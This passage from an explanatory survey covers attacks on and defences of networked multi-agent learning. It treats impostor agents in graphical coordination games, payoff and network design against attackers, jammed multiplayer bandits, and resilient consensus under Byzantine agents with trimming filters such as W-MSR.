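Paarporn and colleagues summarise this by saying that movement matters more to weak attackers and information to strong ones, but what counts as weak depends on α. If x is only 10% better than y, knowing the network helps more than moving for any attacker that can reach more than 10% of the agents. Paarporn and colleagues suggest that a designer could use the comparison to decide whether to hide the network's structure or make it harder for an attacker to change targets.

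### The kindest placement

Paarporn and colleagues assume that a static attacker who does not know the network ends up with the placement that harms the team least, because any placement does at least that much damage.

When γ is below α, the least harmful placement spreads the impostors thinly enough that no agent stays on y. When γ is above α, it puts some impostors on adjacent agents, where they convert only their own targets, and spreads the rest thinly enough that agents there stay on x. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.75, every agent in one half of the ring has an impostor and plays y, while every second agent in the other half has one and all the agents there stay on x. Efficiency is then halfway between 1 and 0.67.

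An average draw does more damage. Suppose the attacker places impostors on y by lot on a large ring with α = 0.5 and never moves them. The potential function then gives these efficiencies:

| Static impostors on y | γ = 0.25 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kindest placement | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Typical random draw | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Best placement with a map (either convention) | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

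At γ = 0.5, some stretches of the ring have more impostors than others by chance, so the attacker unintentionally splits the team into blocks of x and y that average 30 to 40 agents each.

The gains from movement and from a map both depend on which random static placement is the baseline. An attacker without a map gains from movement at every budget below 100% when compared with the kindest placement. Compared with a typical draw, it gains a lot when γ is well below α, but almost nothing by γ = 0.75, because random static impostors already convert nearly everyone. At γ = 0.75, a map lowers a static attacker's efficiency figure by 0.27 compared with the kindest placement, but by only 0.10 compared with a typical draw. The choice of baseline doesn't affect the crossover at γ = α, because that compares a static attacker with a map to a moving attacker without one.

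### Denser rings

Among the rings that Paarporn and colleagues study, the ordinary ring, where each agent has two neighbours, is the easiest to attack. They also consider d-connected rings, where each agent is linked to its d nearest agents on each side. On these rings, a static attacker that does not know the network does no damage until γ reaches dα. Above that, efficiency falls steadily to 1/(1 + α) at γ = 1. A moving attacker that does not know the network can reduce efficiency to 1/(1 + α) with any positive budget if α is below 1/d. Once α reaches 1/d, neither attacker can do any damage.

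Extra links favour x here, as they do on other networks. With d links per agent, all-x gains dα per agent in potential, while an impostor contributes at most 1. Moving the impostors doesn't remove this limit. Where a long block of y meets a long block of x, an agent at the border has d neighbours on each convention. With an impostor also linked to it, the agent gets d + 1 from playing y and d(1 + α) from playing x, so y can advance freely only if dα is less than 1.

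With α = 0.2, for example, a static attacker that doesn't know the network needs impostors on more than 20% of the agents to do damage on an ordinary ring. It needs more than 40% if each agent is linked to two others on each side (d = 2), and more than 80% if d = 4. At d = 5 it can't do any damage even with an impostor on every agent. With α = 0.5, d = 2 is enough to stop both the static and the moving attacker if they don't know the network.

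The theorems for attackers who know the network cover only the ordinary ring. For other networks, it helps to compare the game with a simpler one, the method that showed a ring to be safe when α exceeds 1. Collins, Hines and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Stochastic Stability in Dynamic and Reactive Environments*, prove that this method is valid for games with two actions per agent. They apply it to mask-wearing in an epidemic, where masks reduce infection and so weaken people's reasons to wear them.

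For impostors, the simpler game again gives every agent a permanent impostor on y. If a group of agents moves from x to y, the potential falls by at least α/2 for each neighbour of each member, and the impostors add back 1 per member. All-x therefore has the highest potential on any network where every agent has more than 2/α neighbours. On such a network, an attacker limited to one impostor per agent can do no long-run damage, even if it knows the network and chooses its targets by watching every move. With α = 0.5, five neighbours per agent are enough.

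### Other networks and shorter times

There seems to be no exact comparison of the four attackers on other kinds of network. Collins and Brown cover lines, complete networks and separate pairs, and one of their attackers also tries to minimise total payoff. But they assume that each connected group agrees on one convention, so that attacker can't create blocks.

On a complete network, every agent is linked to every other, so one target is better than another only if the agents themselves differ. *Optimal Targeting in Super-Modular Games* (2020) studies which players to control in a coordination game. In its analysis of the complete network, players can have different thresholds for switching, and the distribution of thresholds determines which sets of players are enough to make the rest switch. An attacker would need to know the agents' preferences rather than their positions.

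All the efficiencies above also assume unlimited time and almost no mistakes. Paarporn and colleagues simulated all four attackers on rings of 10, 20 and 30 agents, with β = 25 and a million revisions per run. In the journal version, the attackers with a map had a budget of 60% of the agents. With α = 0.5 and 30 agents, average efficiency was 0.64 for the static attacker with a map and 0.57 for the moving one, both close to the predicted values.

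These runs started in the state that the theory predicts, so they are a weak test of whether a team would ever reach it. At β = 25, an agent that would lose 0.5 by switching does so about four times in a million revisions, and the team would have to make several such mistakes in a row to leave the pattern. The runs do show how efficient the blocks are on a small ring.

The runs for the moving attacker without a map are more informative because they started from random actions. On the ring of ten, average efficiency was 0.72, compared with a predicted 0.67. An average of 0.72 would result if 25 of the 30 runs ended on all-y and five on all-x. With 20 or 30 agents, the average was 0.68, which matches a single run ending on all-x.

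The outcome of such a run depends on which convention takes over first. At this value of β, a block of y grows when the next agent on x has an impostor, and shrinks when the agent at its end has none. If 60% of the agents have impostors at any time, y usually wins. If only 10% do, x would usually win on a ring of 30, and the team would stay there because the first agent to leave all-x loses 2 even with an impostor's help. The chance of an agent leaving in one revision is about 2 in 10²². A tiny budget is therefore enough in theory, but it would not move the team off x in this simulation.

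A lower β speeds up the process, but the agents then keep making mistakes, and the efficiency formulas no longer hold exactly. *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality* (2026) studies how a network's shape affects coordination among log-linear learners who respond imperfectly.

### Other learning rules

The relative effect of random and deliberate disturbance also depends on how the agents learn. In *Robustness of Stochastic Learning Dynamics to Player Heterogeneity in Games*, Jaleel, Abbas and Shamma (2019) replace one member of a population with a "confused" player, who acts at random, or a "stubborn" one, who never changes its action. They show that under certain conditions a single such player can significantly alter the long-run behaviour of all the others.

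In *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, Shah and Marden (2026) put the same two players into a group that uses a different rule. Each agent sees only its own actions and payoffs. It is either content and nearly always repeats its action, or discontent and acts at random. The higher its payoff, the more likely it is to become content. If everyone follows the rule, and every group of players can affect someone outside it, the players end up with the highest possible total payoff.

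One of their examples is a prisoner's dilemma. Two players who both choose A get 0.5 each, and two who both choose B get 0.2 each. If they choose differently, the one on B gets 0.8 and the other gets nothing. When both follow the rule, they settle on A and earn 1 in total. If one player deviates, the long-run total depends on how:

| What the deviating player does | What the other player does | Average total payoff |
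|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | Never settles | 0.75 |
| Always plays A | Learns to play B | 0.8 |
| Always plays B | Learns to play B | 0.4 |
| Uses a rule that maximises its own payoff | Settles on A | 0.8 |

Only the deviating player's behaviour differs between these cases. A random player does slightly more damage here than a selfish one, because the selfish player prefers a stable outcome. A player that always chooses B does much more damage than either.

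Shah and Marden prove that when one player is random or stubborn, no learning rule based only on an agent's own actions and payoffs leads the other players to the best outcome in every game of this kind. With so little information, an agent can't tell whether a low payoff comes from a faulty partner or from the game itself. Shah and Marden suggest that robust rules may need to let agents communicate or coordinate.

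## Defending a coordination game by changing the network or the payoffs

In the attacks described so far, the team's payoffs and network stay fixed. A designer can change both before any attack begins, without anyone having to detect an impostor. For the drones choosing between two channels, the designer can program them to value channel x above its true value, or choose which drones are in range of one another.

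### Making x look better than it is

In *A risk-security tradeoff in graphical coordination games*, Paarporn and colleagues let an operator set the perceived payoff gain, a, that agents use when they decide, while the true gain remains α. For example, a software update could make every drone act as if a match on x were worth 1 + a, although the channel's true payoff is still only 1 + α. The operator knows neither the network nor the attack, so it aims to limit the worst-case damage.

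A broad attacker gives every agent one impostor and decides which convention each impostor plays. A focused attacker forces only some of the agents to play one convention permanently. Both know the network and the perceived gain, and neither changes its targets. They differ both in how many agents they reach and in how strongly they influence each one, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of either factor.

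The paper defines risk as 1 minus efficiency, measured at the worst stochastically stable state. The worst-case risk is the highest that any attack of a given kind can cause on any connected network of three or more agents. For broad attacks it is:

| Perceived gain a | Worst-case broad risk |
|---|---|
| Above (j − 1)/j and up to j/(j + 1), for j = 1, 2, 3, … | 1 − j/[(j + 1)(1 + α)] |
| From 1 to 1.5 | 1 − 1/(1 + α) |
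| Above 1.5 | 0 |

The case j = 1 needs only three drones in a line. Suppose a and α are both 0.5, and the attacker puts an x impostor on one end drone and y impostors on the other two. If each drone follows its impostor, the drones on one link both choose y and those on the other link choose differently, so the total payoff is 2 instead of 6. This state has a potential of 4.5, the same as all-x, so both are stable and the risk is 2/3. At a = 0.51, only all-x is stable.

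To split the team at a higher perceived gain, the attacker needs a larger star, in which one central agent has j + 1 neighbours. Only one of those links is mismatched, so the loss is a smaller share of the total. Once a reaches 1, the attacker can no longer split any team and can only convert all of it to y, and above 1.5 it can't do that either.

These figures are for the best attack. If a coin toss decided which convention each impostor played, the average risk for the three drones would be 0.21 instead of 0.67 at a = 0.5, and 0.04 instead of 0.33 at a = 0.51. Every agent has an impostor in both the random and the best attack, so the difference comes entirely from which convention each impostor plays.

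### The price of a higher gain

Raising the perceived gain makes agents favour x too much, and a focused attacker can exploit this. For example, suppose a central drone has three neighbours, two of them forced to play y and one forced to play x. At the true gain of 0.5, the central drone gets 2 from y and 1.5 from x, so it correctly chooses y. At a perceived gain of 1, both appear to give 2, so it may choose x. The total payoff is then 3 instead of 4, a risk of 1/4.

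This is the worst that can happen at a = 1. In general, the worst-case focused risk is

The value is 1 − (1 + α)/(1 + a) if a is at least α, and 1 − (1 + a)/(1 + α) if a is below α.

A perceived gain below the true one raises the focused risk without lowering the broad risk, so the operator should never choose it. For a true gain of 0.5, the two formulas give:

| Perceived gain | Broad risk | Focused risk |
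|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Just above 1.5 | 0 | 0.40 |

The step from 0.5 to 0.51 reduces broad risk with almost no increase in focused risk, because the worst attack at 0.5 depends on an exact tie. Each further reduction in broad risk substantially increases focused risk.

The two columns use different baselines. Broad risk compares the team's payoff with that of all-x, the best it could do with no attacker. Focused risk compares it with the best the team could do given the agents the attacker has forced. Without an attack, the central drone and its three neighbours could earn 9. Forcing the three neighbours lowers the best possible total to 4, and no perceived gain can prevent that. Only the further fall from 4 to 3 counts as focused risk. A focused risk of zero therefore means that the remaining agents do as well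 as they still can, even though the team may have lost most of its payoff. This happens when a = α, because the potential is then half the true total payoff.

The operator needs to know the true gain but not the network, though knowing more about the network would allow a smaller change to the payoffs. The limit of 1.5 comes from teams of three. For a team of n agents, Paarporn and colleagues prove that any perceived gain above n/(n − 1) removes the broad risk. With ten agents, a perceived gain just above 1.11 is enough, and the focused risk is then at most about 0.29 instead of 0.40. On a ring, any perceived gain above 1 is enough. A dense enough network needs no change to the payoffs.

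A gain above n/(n − 1) also protects against impostors that move, as long as no agent ever has more than one at a time. This follows from the earlier comparison with a game in which every agent permanently has a y impostor.

### Drawing the gain by lot

An operator can improve the tradeoff by drawing the gain at random once, before learning starts. The attacker knows the possible gains and their probabilities but not which one was drawn.

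An attack designed to work at one gain also works at lower gains, because agents that stay on y at some perceived gain also stay on y when x looks less attractive. At higher gains it may fail completely. The worst-case expected broad risk is therefore the largest value, over the possible gains, of

(probability of drawing this gain or a lower one) × (broad risk at this gain).

For focused attacks the direction is reversed, and the formula uses the probability of drawing this gain or a higher one. With a true gain of 0.5, some possible strategies are:

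| Operator's strategy | Expected broad risk | Expected focused risk |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 or just above 1.5, with equal chances | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 (30%), 1 (30%) or just above 1.5 (40%) | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The mixture of three gains lowers both risks, but this depends partly on keeping the draw secret. If the attacker learned the result before attacking, the expected risks would rise to 0.30 and 0.24. Seeing the draw wouldn't help an attacker against the equal mixture of two gains, because each of those gains is vulnerable to only one kind of attack.

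Mixing more gains lowers the risk further. Paarporn and colleagues find the best mixtures by linear programming and plot them for a true gain of 0.25. In that case, an operator who keeps the broad risk at 0.2 must accept a focused risk of 0.375 with a single gain, about 0.19 with the best mixture of five gains close to the ends of their ranges, and about 0.14 with the best mixture of 300 gains. The paper does not identify the limit of this improvement.

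All these figures are averages over the random draw of the gain. Under the three-gain mixture, three teams in ten run at a perceived gain of 0.5 and could lose two thirds of their payoff to a well-chosen broad attack. Randomising makes more sense for someone who runs many separate teams than for someone with a single team that must not fail.

### Arranging a limited number of links

The operator can also change the network. Extra links help if the agents' random mistakes are the only problem. *On the role of network structure in learning to coordinate* (2024) considers adding links to make log-linear learners more likely to reach the best state without raising β. In the drones' game, a new link can only raise the share of time on all-x, because no other state gains more potential from it. For three drones with α = 0.5 and β = 1, closing a line into a ring raises that share from 46% to 68%.

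The operator may have only a limited number of links, though, and the best way to arrange them depends on the attacker. Collins and Brown give the operator m links for 2m agents. The attacker then sees the network and places k impostors, all playing y, and can attach any number of them to the same agent. A malicious attacker wants to minimise the total payoff. An advertiser wants as many agents as possible to play y, regardless of their payoffs.

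As before, each agent on y loses a small payoff p. Converting a connected group takes α impostors per link plus p per agent, with the total rounded up, and the team loses 2α per link plus p per agent. Converting a lone agent takes one impostor, and the team loses only p. A malicious attacker therefore prefers connected groups, while an advertiser prefers whichever targets convert the most agents per impostor.

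Collins and Brown compare three designs:

- The line connects m + 1 agents in a row and leaves the other m − 1 alone.
- The complete design packs the links into as few agents as possible, all linked to one another, and leaves everyone else alone.
- The sparse design makes m separate pairs, with nobody left over.

In the paper's main example, the best design changes at budgets of 117 and 183 impostors. The paper does not state the parameters, but 66 links among 132 agents, with α = 1 and p = 0.75, give exactly these numbers.

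With those values, the line has 67 agents, and converting it takes 66 + 50.25 impostors, or 117 after rounding up. With fewer, either attacker can convert only the 65 lone agents, which reduces the team's payoff by less than a fifth. The line is hardest to convert because it spreads the links over as many agents as a single group can hold, and each of them is reluctant to incur p.

The complete design has a group of only 12 agents, which 75 impostors can convert, and 120 lone agents, which take one impostor each. A malicious attacker would convert the group as soon as it had 75 impostors. The lone agents act as decoys only for an attacker that wants to convert as many agents as possible, such as an advertiser, which would rather use 75 impostors to convert 75 lone agents. The advertiser has no reason to attack the group until it has 183 impostors. It could then convert the group with 75 and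 108 lone agents with the rest, for a total of 120, the same number as if it had converted all the lone agents instead.

The share of the maximum payoff that remains in this example is:

| Impostors | Line, either attacker | Complete, malicious attacker | Complete, advertiser | Sparse, either attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 83% | 83% | 83% | 73% |
| 100 | 82% | 39% | 72% | 56% |
| 150 | 22% | 25% | 66% | 34% |
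| 190 | 13% | 14% | 14% | 16% |

### Planning for the wrong attacker

When the operator doesn't know which attacker it will face, planning for the malicious one guarantees a minimum payoff. Collins and Brown ask how much payoff this caution loses if the attacker turns out to be an advertiser. They measure the loss by relative regret, which is the payoff the operator could have gained by planning for the right attacker, divided by the payoff it actually gets.

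With fewer than 117 impostors, a cautious operator gives up very little. The line is within 2p of the best possible design against a malicious attacker. Against an advertiser, the operator could do slightly better by splitting the line into several smaller trees, since each extra tree protects one more lone agent. But that agent is worth only p, and trees that are too small are easy to convert. Relative regret therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/√m as the team grows. In the example, the possible improvement is about 3.5%, based on the bounds in the proof.

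When there are between 117 and 183 impostors, an operator that prepares for a malicious attacker gives up much of the payoff if the attacker turns out to be only an advertiser. With 150 impostors, such an operator chooses pairs and keeps 34% of the payoff. The complete design would have kept 66% against an advertiser, so the relative regret is about 96%. An operator that expects an advertiser but faces a malicious attacker keeps 25% instead of 34%, a relative regret of 33%.

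With more than 183 impostors, there is little left to protect, but pairs are the best of the three designs against both attackers, so the choice of design no longer depends on the attacker's aim.

Against a malicious attacker with exactly 117 impostors, two separate lines of 34 agents keep a total payoff of 129, while pairs keep 127.5. Collins and Brown are therefore not quite right that pairs are the best of all networks against such an attacker from 117 impostors upwards when α + 2p is above 2, as it is here. Pairs also do well partly because of rounding, since α + 2p is 2.5 but the attacker needs three whole impostors for each pair. If α + 2p is 2 or less, two impostors are enough for a pair, and the complete design is better against a malicious attacker with a large budget.

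The operator also has to know the attacker's budget, meaning how many impostors it has. The line keeps 82% of the payoff against 116 impostors but only 31% against a malicious attacker with 117. Pairs lose payoff gradually, at 3.5 units out of 264 for every three impostors, so an operator that is unsure of the budget may prefer pairs even when its best guess is below 117.

### Why the line depends on agreement

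Collins and Brown's formula relies on each connected group settling on one convention. An attacker that keeps redrawing its targets can convert a group using far fewer impostors than the formula requires, as in the ring of ten.

If the impostors stay in place, the attacker can instead isolate agents along the line. An agent in the middle of the line gets 4 from its two neighbours by playing x. With five impostors, it gets 5 − 0.75 = 4.25 by playing y, so it switches, and both its links stop producing a payoff. If the attacker does this to every third agent along part of the line, the pairs in between still prefer x. With 100 impostors, the attacker can isolate 20 agents this way, and the team keeps 34% of its payoff instead of the 82% in the table.

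Pairs don't have this weakness. When one member of a pair switches to y, the other follows, because matching on y gives a payoff of 1 − 0.75 and staying on x gives 0. Pairs therefore still keep 56% against 100 fixed impostors, and the sparse design beats the line at a budget for which Collins and Brown recommend the line. Whether the targets change over time matters as much here as the attacker's goal.

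### Players that cannot tell a jammed channel from a crowded one

Changing the learning rule is another option, and a related problem shows what it can achieve. In a multi-player bandit, several players repeatedly choose among options, called arms, whose average rewards are unknown. If the arms are radio channels, two players on the same channel both get nothing, so the players have to spread out. An attacker can also jam a channel so that anyone on it gets nothing. A player that gets nothing can't tell whether it collided with another player or was jammed.

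Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Heterogeneous Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits Robust To Adversarial Attacks*, start from the kind of rule that Shah and Marden found fragile, in which players can be content or discontent. Under this rule, a sudden reward of zero can make a content player discontent, so a short burst of jamming while the players are learning can leave them with a bad assignment of channels long afterwards.

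In the new version, a content player that repeats its usual action stays content whatever payoff it receives. This stops the attacker from making it discontent, but also stops it from noticing a real collision. The players therefore exchange one-bit messages about their moods. If anyone is discontent, the content players usually become discontent too, and everyone searches again.

Magesh and Veeravalli use resistance trees to prove that the only stochastically stable state is the best assignment with every player content. A discontent player that receives reward u becomes content with probability ε^(1 − u), where ε is a small number, so this transition has resistance 1 − u. In their example with three players and three channels, the best assignment gives average rewards of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, so its total resistance is 1, compared with 1.2 for the next best assignment. Jamming a channel raises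 the resistance further, but only while it lasts.

As with random impostors, the long-run result depends on the moment when change is easiest. This helped the attacker in the drone case, but here it helps the players, because they will eventually all try the best assignment while nobody is jamming it.

This is why the proof needs some chance at every step that the attacker leaves a channel alone. The theorem doesn't cover an attacker that permanently jams one channel. The players also need distinct identity numbers and messages that the attacker can't interfere with. The attacker must also be limited to setting rewards to zero. The players take turns while measuring the channels, so they know that any zero comes from an attack and discard it. They couldn't recognise an attack that halved the rewards in this way.

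Under the guarantee, the total loss compared with the best assignment on unjammed channels grows no faster than the number of steps in which the attacker jams anything, plus a term that grows slightly faster than the logarithm of the total number of steps. An attacker that is active in one step out of ten can keep causing losses indefinitely, but it can no longer mislead the players about which assignment is best. The experiment tests only part of what the theorem covers, because its attacker picks a channel at random and is active only during the learning phases.

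*Square-Root Regret for Adversarial Multiplayer Bandits without Collision Information or Shared Randomness* (Gan, 2026) uses no protected messages. An adversary sets the reward of every arm in every round before play begins, and the players can signal only by colliding on purpose. A sender either joins the receiver's arm or stays away. If the receiver gets a positive reward, it knows that the sender stayed away and learns one piece of the message, but it learns nothing if it gets zero.

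The adversary can jam these signals by setting rewards to zero. Gan measures regret against the best fixed set of arms under the same rewards, and that set also earns nothing when every arm's reward is zero. Jamming therefore delays the message but also removes the regret that the delay could cause. Magesh and Veeravalli use a stricter measure, which counts every reward lost to jamming against the players.

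Gan proves that the regret over T rounds grows only as √T, apart from logarithmic factors. Earlier researchers had conjectured that even two players could not do better than T^(2/3). For a million rounds, ignoring the other factors, the regret would be 1,000 rather than 10,000.

The adversary may know the players' whole strategy, including a public table of possible schedules. After the adversary has fixed the rewards, one player privately picks a row of the table and communicates the choice through collisions. Like the operator's random gain, this works because the attacker has to commit first. If the adversary can react to what the players do, and the players have no shared source of randomness, their regret grows in proportion to T whatever strategy they use. This is true even with only two players and three arms, and even if the players are told about every collision.

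## Consensus under noise and under malicious agents

When agents reach consensus by repeatedly averaging their values, random noise makes the agreed value drift slowly, whereas a single agent that never updates pulls all the others to its own value. For example, a drone whose jammed altimeter keeps reporting the same altitude would pull the whole team's estimate to that reading.

### A gust and a stuck altimeter

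The three drones in a line from the earlier example are again at heights x₁, x₂ and x₃. In every round, each drone moves to the unweighted average of its own height and its neighbours' heights. A gust then shifts each drone by a random error with mean zero and standard deviation σ, independent of all other errors.

Averaging leaves the weighted mean c = (2x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃)/7 unchanged, so only the gusts can move it. Each round adds an independent error to c with variance (4 + 9 + 4)σ²/49, or about 0.35σ². After t rounds, c has typically moved about 0.59σ√t from its starting value.

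The gap between the end drones, x₁ − x₃, doesn't grow this way. Averaging halves it every round, and the gusts then add 2σ² to its variance. The variance v therefore settles at 8σ²/3, the solution of v = v/4 + 2σ². If σ is one metre, the end drones stay about 1.6 metres apart however long they fly. Their common height is typically off by 6 metres after 100 rounds and by 59 metres after 10,000.

In *Distributed Average Consensus with Least-Mean-Square Deviation*, Xiao, Boyd and Kim (2007) study the same kind of noise on general networks. They look for the weights that minimize the agents' steady-state deviation from their average. When the weights are symmetric, the average drifts by about σ√(t/n), so larger teams drift more slowly. If the errors are only in the messages, agents can stop the drift by giving their neighbours' reports less and less weight over time.

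Now suppose there are no gusts, but the third drone is stuck at 150 metres. Let s be the sum of the other two drones' distances from 150 metres. After the next round, the first drone is s/2 from 150 metres and the middle one is s/3 from it, so s shrinks by a sixth. From starting heights of 100 and 110 metres, the two drones reach 141 and 144 metres after ten rounds, and both reach 149 metres after 20.

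Pasqualetti, Bicchi and Bullo (2010) prove in *Consensus Computation in Unreliable Networks* that one agent with a constant value can steer all the others to that value on any connected network. If the agent keeps changing its value, it may prevent agreement. A constant agent's position in the network affects only how quickly the others converge. The other drones come within a metre of 150 after 22 rounds when the end drone is stuck at that value, and after six when the middle drone is.

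Even a small constant error eventually does more damage than much larger random ones, because it never averages out. If the gusts push one end drone upwards by an average of 0.1σ per round, c rises by 2/7 of that amount each round, and after about 425 rounds the accumulated rise exceeds the typical random drift.

An agent can also lie about its starting value and then follow the rule. In the three-drone line, an end drone that does this with a height 35 metres too high raises the final height by 10 metres. Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram (2022), in *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control*, point out that no algorithm can detect this, because only the lying agent knows its true starting value. A defence can only limit how far such a lie moves the result.

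### How many liars a team can tolerate

Computer scientists first asked when a network of n agents can reach exact agreement if B of them are Byzantine, meaning that they may tell different neighbours different things. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) restates the classical answer. On a complete network, where all agents can talk to one another, agreement is possible if and only if n ≥ 3B + 1, and it takes at least B + 1 rounds. On other networks, the connectivity, which is the smallest number of agents whose removal would split the network, must also be above 2B.

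An example with three drones, one of them a liar, shows why fewer than a third of the agents can be liars if the honest ones are to be sure of agreeing. Drone 1 announces a channel to drones 2 and 3, which then tell each other what they heard. Suppose drone 2 heard x, but drone 3 reports having heard y. Either drone 1 told them different things or drone 3 is lying, and drone 2 cannot tell which because it gets the same messages in both cases. It therefore has to choose x, since drone 1 may be honest and they would need to agree. By the same reasoning, drone 3 has to choose y if it heard y from drone 1 and x from drone 2. So if drone 1 is the liar and sends x to drone 2 and y to drone 3, the two honest drones disagree. With a fourth drone, each receiver can take the majority of three reports.

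The limit on connectivity also comes from a majority argument. If the connectivity is 2B + 1, any two agents have 2B + 1 separate paths between them. At most B of these pass through a malicious agent, so if a message is sent along every path, at least B + 1 copies, a majority, arrive intact.

Agents that crash are much easier to tolerate than Byzantine agents, because they stop sending messages but never send false ones. On a complete network with synchronised rounds, a team can reach agreement despite any number of crashes, as long as some agents survive. Every agent repeats all the values it has received for B + 1 rounds. With at most B crashes, at least one of those rounds has no crash, after which all the survivors hold the same list and can choose, for example, its smallest value. On other networks, the survivors only have to stay connected, which requires a connectivity of B + 1. Among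 ten fully linked drones, exact agreement is possible with at most three Byzantine agents, but eight drones could crash and the remaining two would still agree.

Pasqualetti and colleagues study faulty agents, a case between noise and malicious agents. Faulty agents send wrong values at random, without knowing the network or coordinating, while malicious agents know everything and work together. For the other agents to identify k faulty agents, the network's connectivity must be at least k + 1, compared with 2k + 1 for k malicious agents. This holds for almost any choice of averaging weights. Both bounds cover every placement of the k agents, so the difference between them comes only from how the agents behave. An ordinary ring has a connectivity of two, so its members can identify one faulty agent but no malicious ones. If each agent has links to its three nearest neighbours on each side,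 the connectivity is six, which is enough to identify five faulty agents or two malicious ones.

In that model, every agent sends the same message to all its neighbours, as it would by radio. The requirement that n ≥ 3B + 1 then disappears, because no agent can send two neighbours different messages. On a complete network, every agent receives every starting value directly.

These methods require a lot of knowledge and computation from each agent. Pirani and colleagues give an example with six agents that start from 3, −1, 4, −4, 7 and 11. Agent 4 secretly adds errors of −8 and −12 to its first two updates. Agent 1 knows the whole network and all the weights. From its neighbours' values at the start and after each of the two updates, it works out that only agent 4 could be malicious and recovers all six starting values. Agent 6 can't do the same, because only two separate paths connect it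 to agent 2 and its observations are consistent with either agent 4 or agent 5 being malicious. In a team of 100 with three malicious agents, an agent that tested every possible set of culprits would have to check 161,700 sets.

### Discarding the extremes

A trimming filter needs far less knowledge and computation. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) analyses the best-known version, W-MSR (Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced), in detail. Each agent needs only its neighbours' values and F, the assumed maximum number of malicious neighbours.

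Suppose an agent's own value is 4, it receives 2, 3, 5 and 50, and F = 1. In each round it takes these steps:

1. It sorts the values it has received: 2, 3, 5, 50.
2. It looks at the values above its own, which are 5 and 50, and discards the F largest. Here that means 50. If there were fewer than F values above its own, it would discard them all.
3. It does the same with the values below its own, and discards 2.
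4. It averages the remaining values with its own: (3 + 4 + 5)/3 = 4.

Without the filter, the average would be 12.8. The agent never discards its own value, though older filters of this type sometimes did. If its own value were 1, no other value would be lower, so the agent would discard only 50 and move to the average of 1, 2, 3 and 5, which is 2.75.

An agent with at most F malicious neighbours can never leave the range of the normal agents' values. A false value above that range can survive the filter only if F others at least as high are discarded first, which would take F + 1 malicious neighbours. This protection works on any network, but it doesn't ensure that the agents agree.

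### Which networks are robust enough

Agreement depends on how the network connects agents that hold different values. Suppose one group of agents has high values and another has low ones. An agent in the high group discards up to F lower values, so it is sure to lower its own value only if it has at least F + 1 neighbours outside its group. The same applies in reverse to agents in the low group.

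Zhang and Sundaram (2011) introduced r-robustness in *Robustness of Information Diffusion Algorithms to Locally Bounded Adversaries*. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-empty groups with no members in common, at least one group has a member with r or more neighbours outside that group.

The one well-connected member might itself be malicious, so LeBlanc and colleagues add a stricter version. A network is (r, s)-robust if, for any two such groups, either every member of one group has at least r neighbours outside it, or at least s agents across the two groups each have at least r neighbours outside their own group.

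The robustness that the filter needs depends on how many malicious agents there are and where they can be. In the F-total model, the whole network contains at most F of them. In the F-local model, each normal agent has at most F malicious neighbours, so a large network can contain many more than F in all. For agents that send everyone the same value, and for Byzantine agents, LeBlanc and colleagues give these conditions:

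| Threat | Network that the filter needs |
|---|---|
| At most F malicious agents in all (F-total) | (F + 1, F + 1)-robust, which is both necessary and sufficient |
| At most F malicious neighbours per normal agent (F-local) | (2F + 1)-robust is sufficient, and (F + 1)-robust is necessary |
| Byzantine agents, in either model | (F + 1)-robust after removing the Byzantine agents, which is both necessary and sufficient |

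The figure of 2F + 1 in the F-local case can't be lowered for all networks. Zhang and Sundaram show this with an agent that has 2F neighbours, F of them malicious. If the malicious neighbours repeat the agent's own value, only F of the values it receives differ from its own, so it discards all of those and never changes its value.

These conditions cover every possible placement of the malicious agents and every false value they could send. An attacker that knows the network and picks the best F positions therefore gains nothing if the network meets the conditions. If the network fails the F-total condition, the proof shows which agents to take over. The attacker finds two groups in which at most F agents have enough outside neighbours, and takes over exactly those agents. The other agents in the two groups then keep their original values forever.

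A robust network doesn't need many links. For example, a network of eight drones in a ring, each also linked to a ninth in the centre, has only 16 links, but with F = 1 it withstands one malicious drone in any position, including the centre. This is because any group of some but not all of the ring drones has ends, and each end drone has at least two neighbours outside the group: the next drone along the ring and the centre.

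### Two cliques that never agree

A network can have many more links and still fail with no attacker present. Zhang and Sundaram give a construction of this kind, and Pirani and colleagues use its simplest case. In a network of two groups of ten drones, each drone is linked to every other drone in its group and to one partner in the other group. This network has 100 links, and splitting it would require removing ten drones. By the classical limit, its members could identify four malicious drones if they knew the whole network.

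Suppose one group starts at 100 metres and the other at 200, and every drone uses the filter with F = 1. Each drone in the lower group receives nine reports of 100 and one of 200, and discards the 200. Each drone in the upper group likewise discards its one report of 100, so no drone ever moves. With plain averaging, the gap would shrink by 18% per round. The network is only 1-robust, because no drone has more than one neighbour in the other group.

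One extra link fixes this. If a drone in the lower group has two neighbours in the upper group, it can discard only one of their values, so it moves up a little. Its group-mates then see two values above their own, discard the higher one and move up too. The extra link also makes the network (2, 2)-robust, so it withstands one malicious drone anywhere. But the gap between the groups closes slowly, taking about 37 rounds to halve, compared with three or four for plain averaging.

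### What trimming costs

Besides slowing agreement, trimming loses information, because it discards honest values as well as false ones. Suppose five fully linked drones start at 0, 0, 0, 0 and 100 metres, and none is malicious. With F = 1, the four drones at 0 discard the outlier every time, and the fifth drone descends to 0. They agree on 0 rather than the true average of 20, even if the fifth drone was the only one with a working altimeter.

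The filter also does not protect against a malicious agent whose value stays within the normal range. LeBlanc and colleagues simulated a network of 14 agents in which the agent with the most neighbours was malicious. The others started with values between 0 and 1. The malicious agent pushed them out of this range under plain averaging but not under the filter. Even with the filter, it could have steered them to any value in the range by keeping its own value fixed there.

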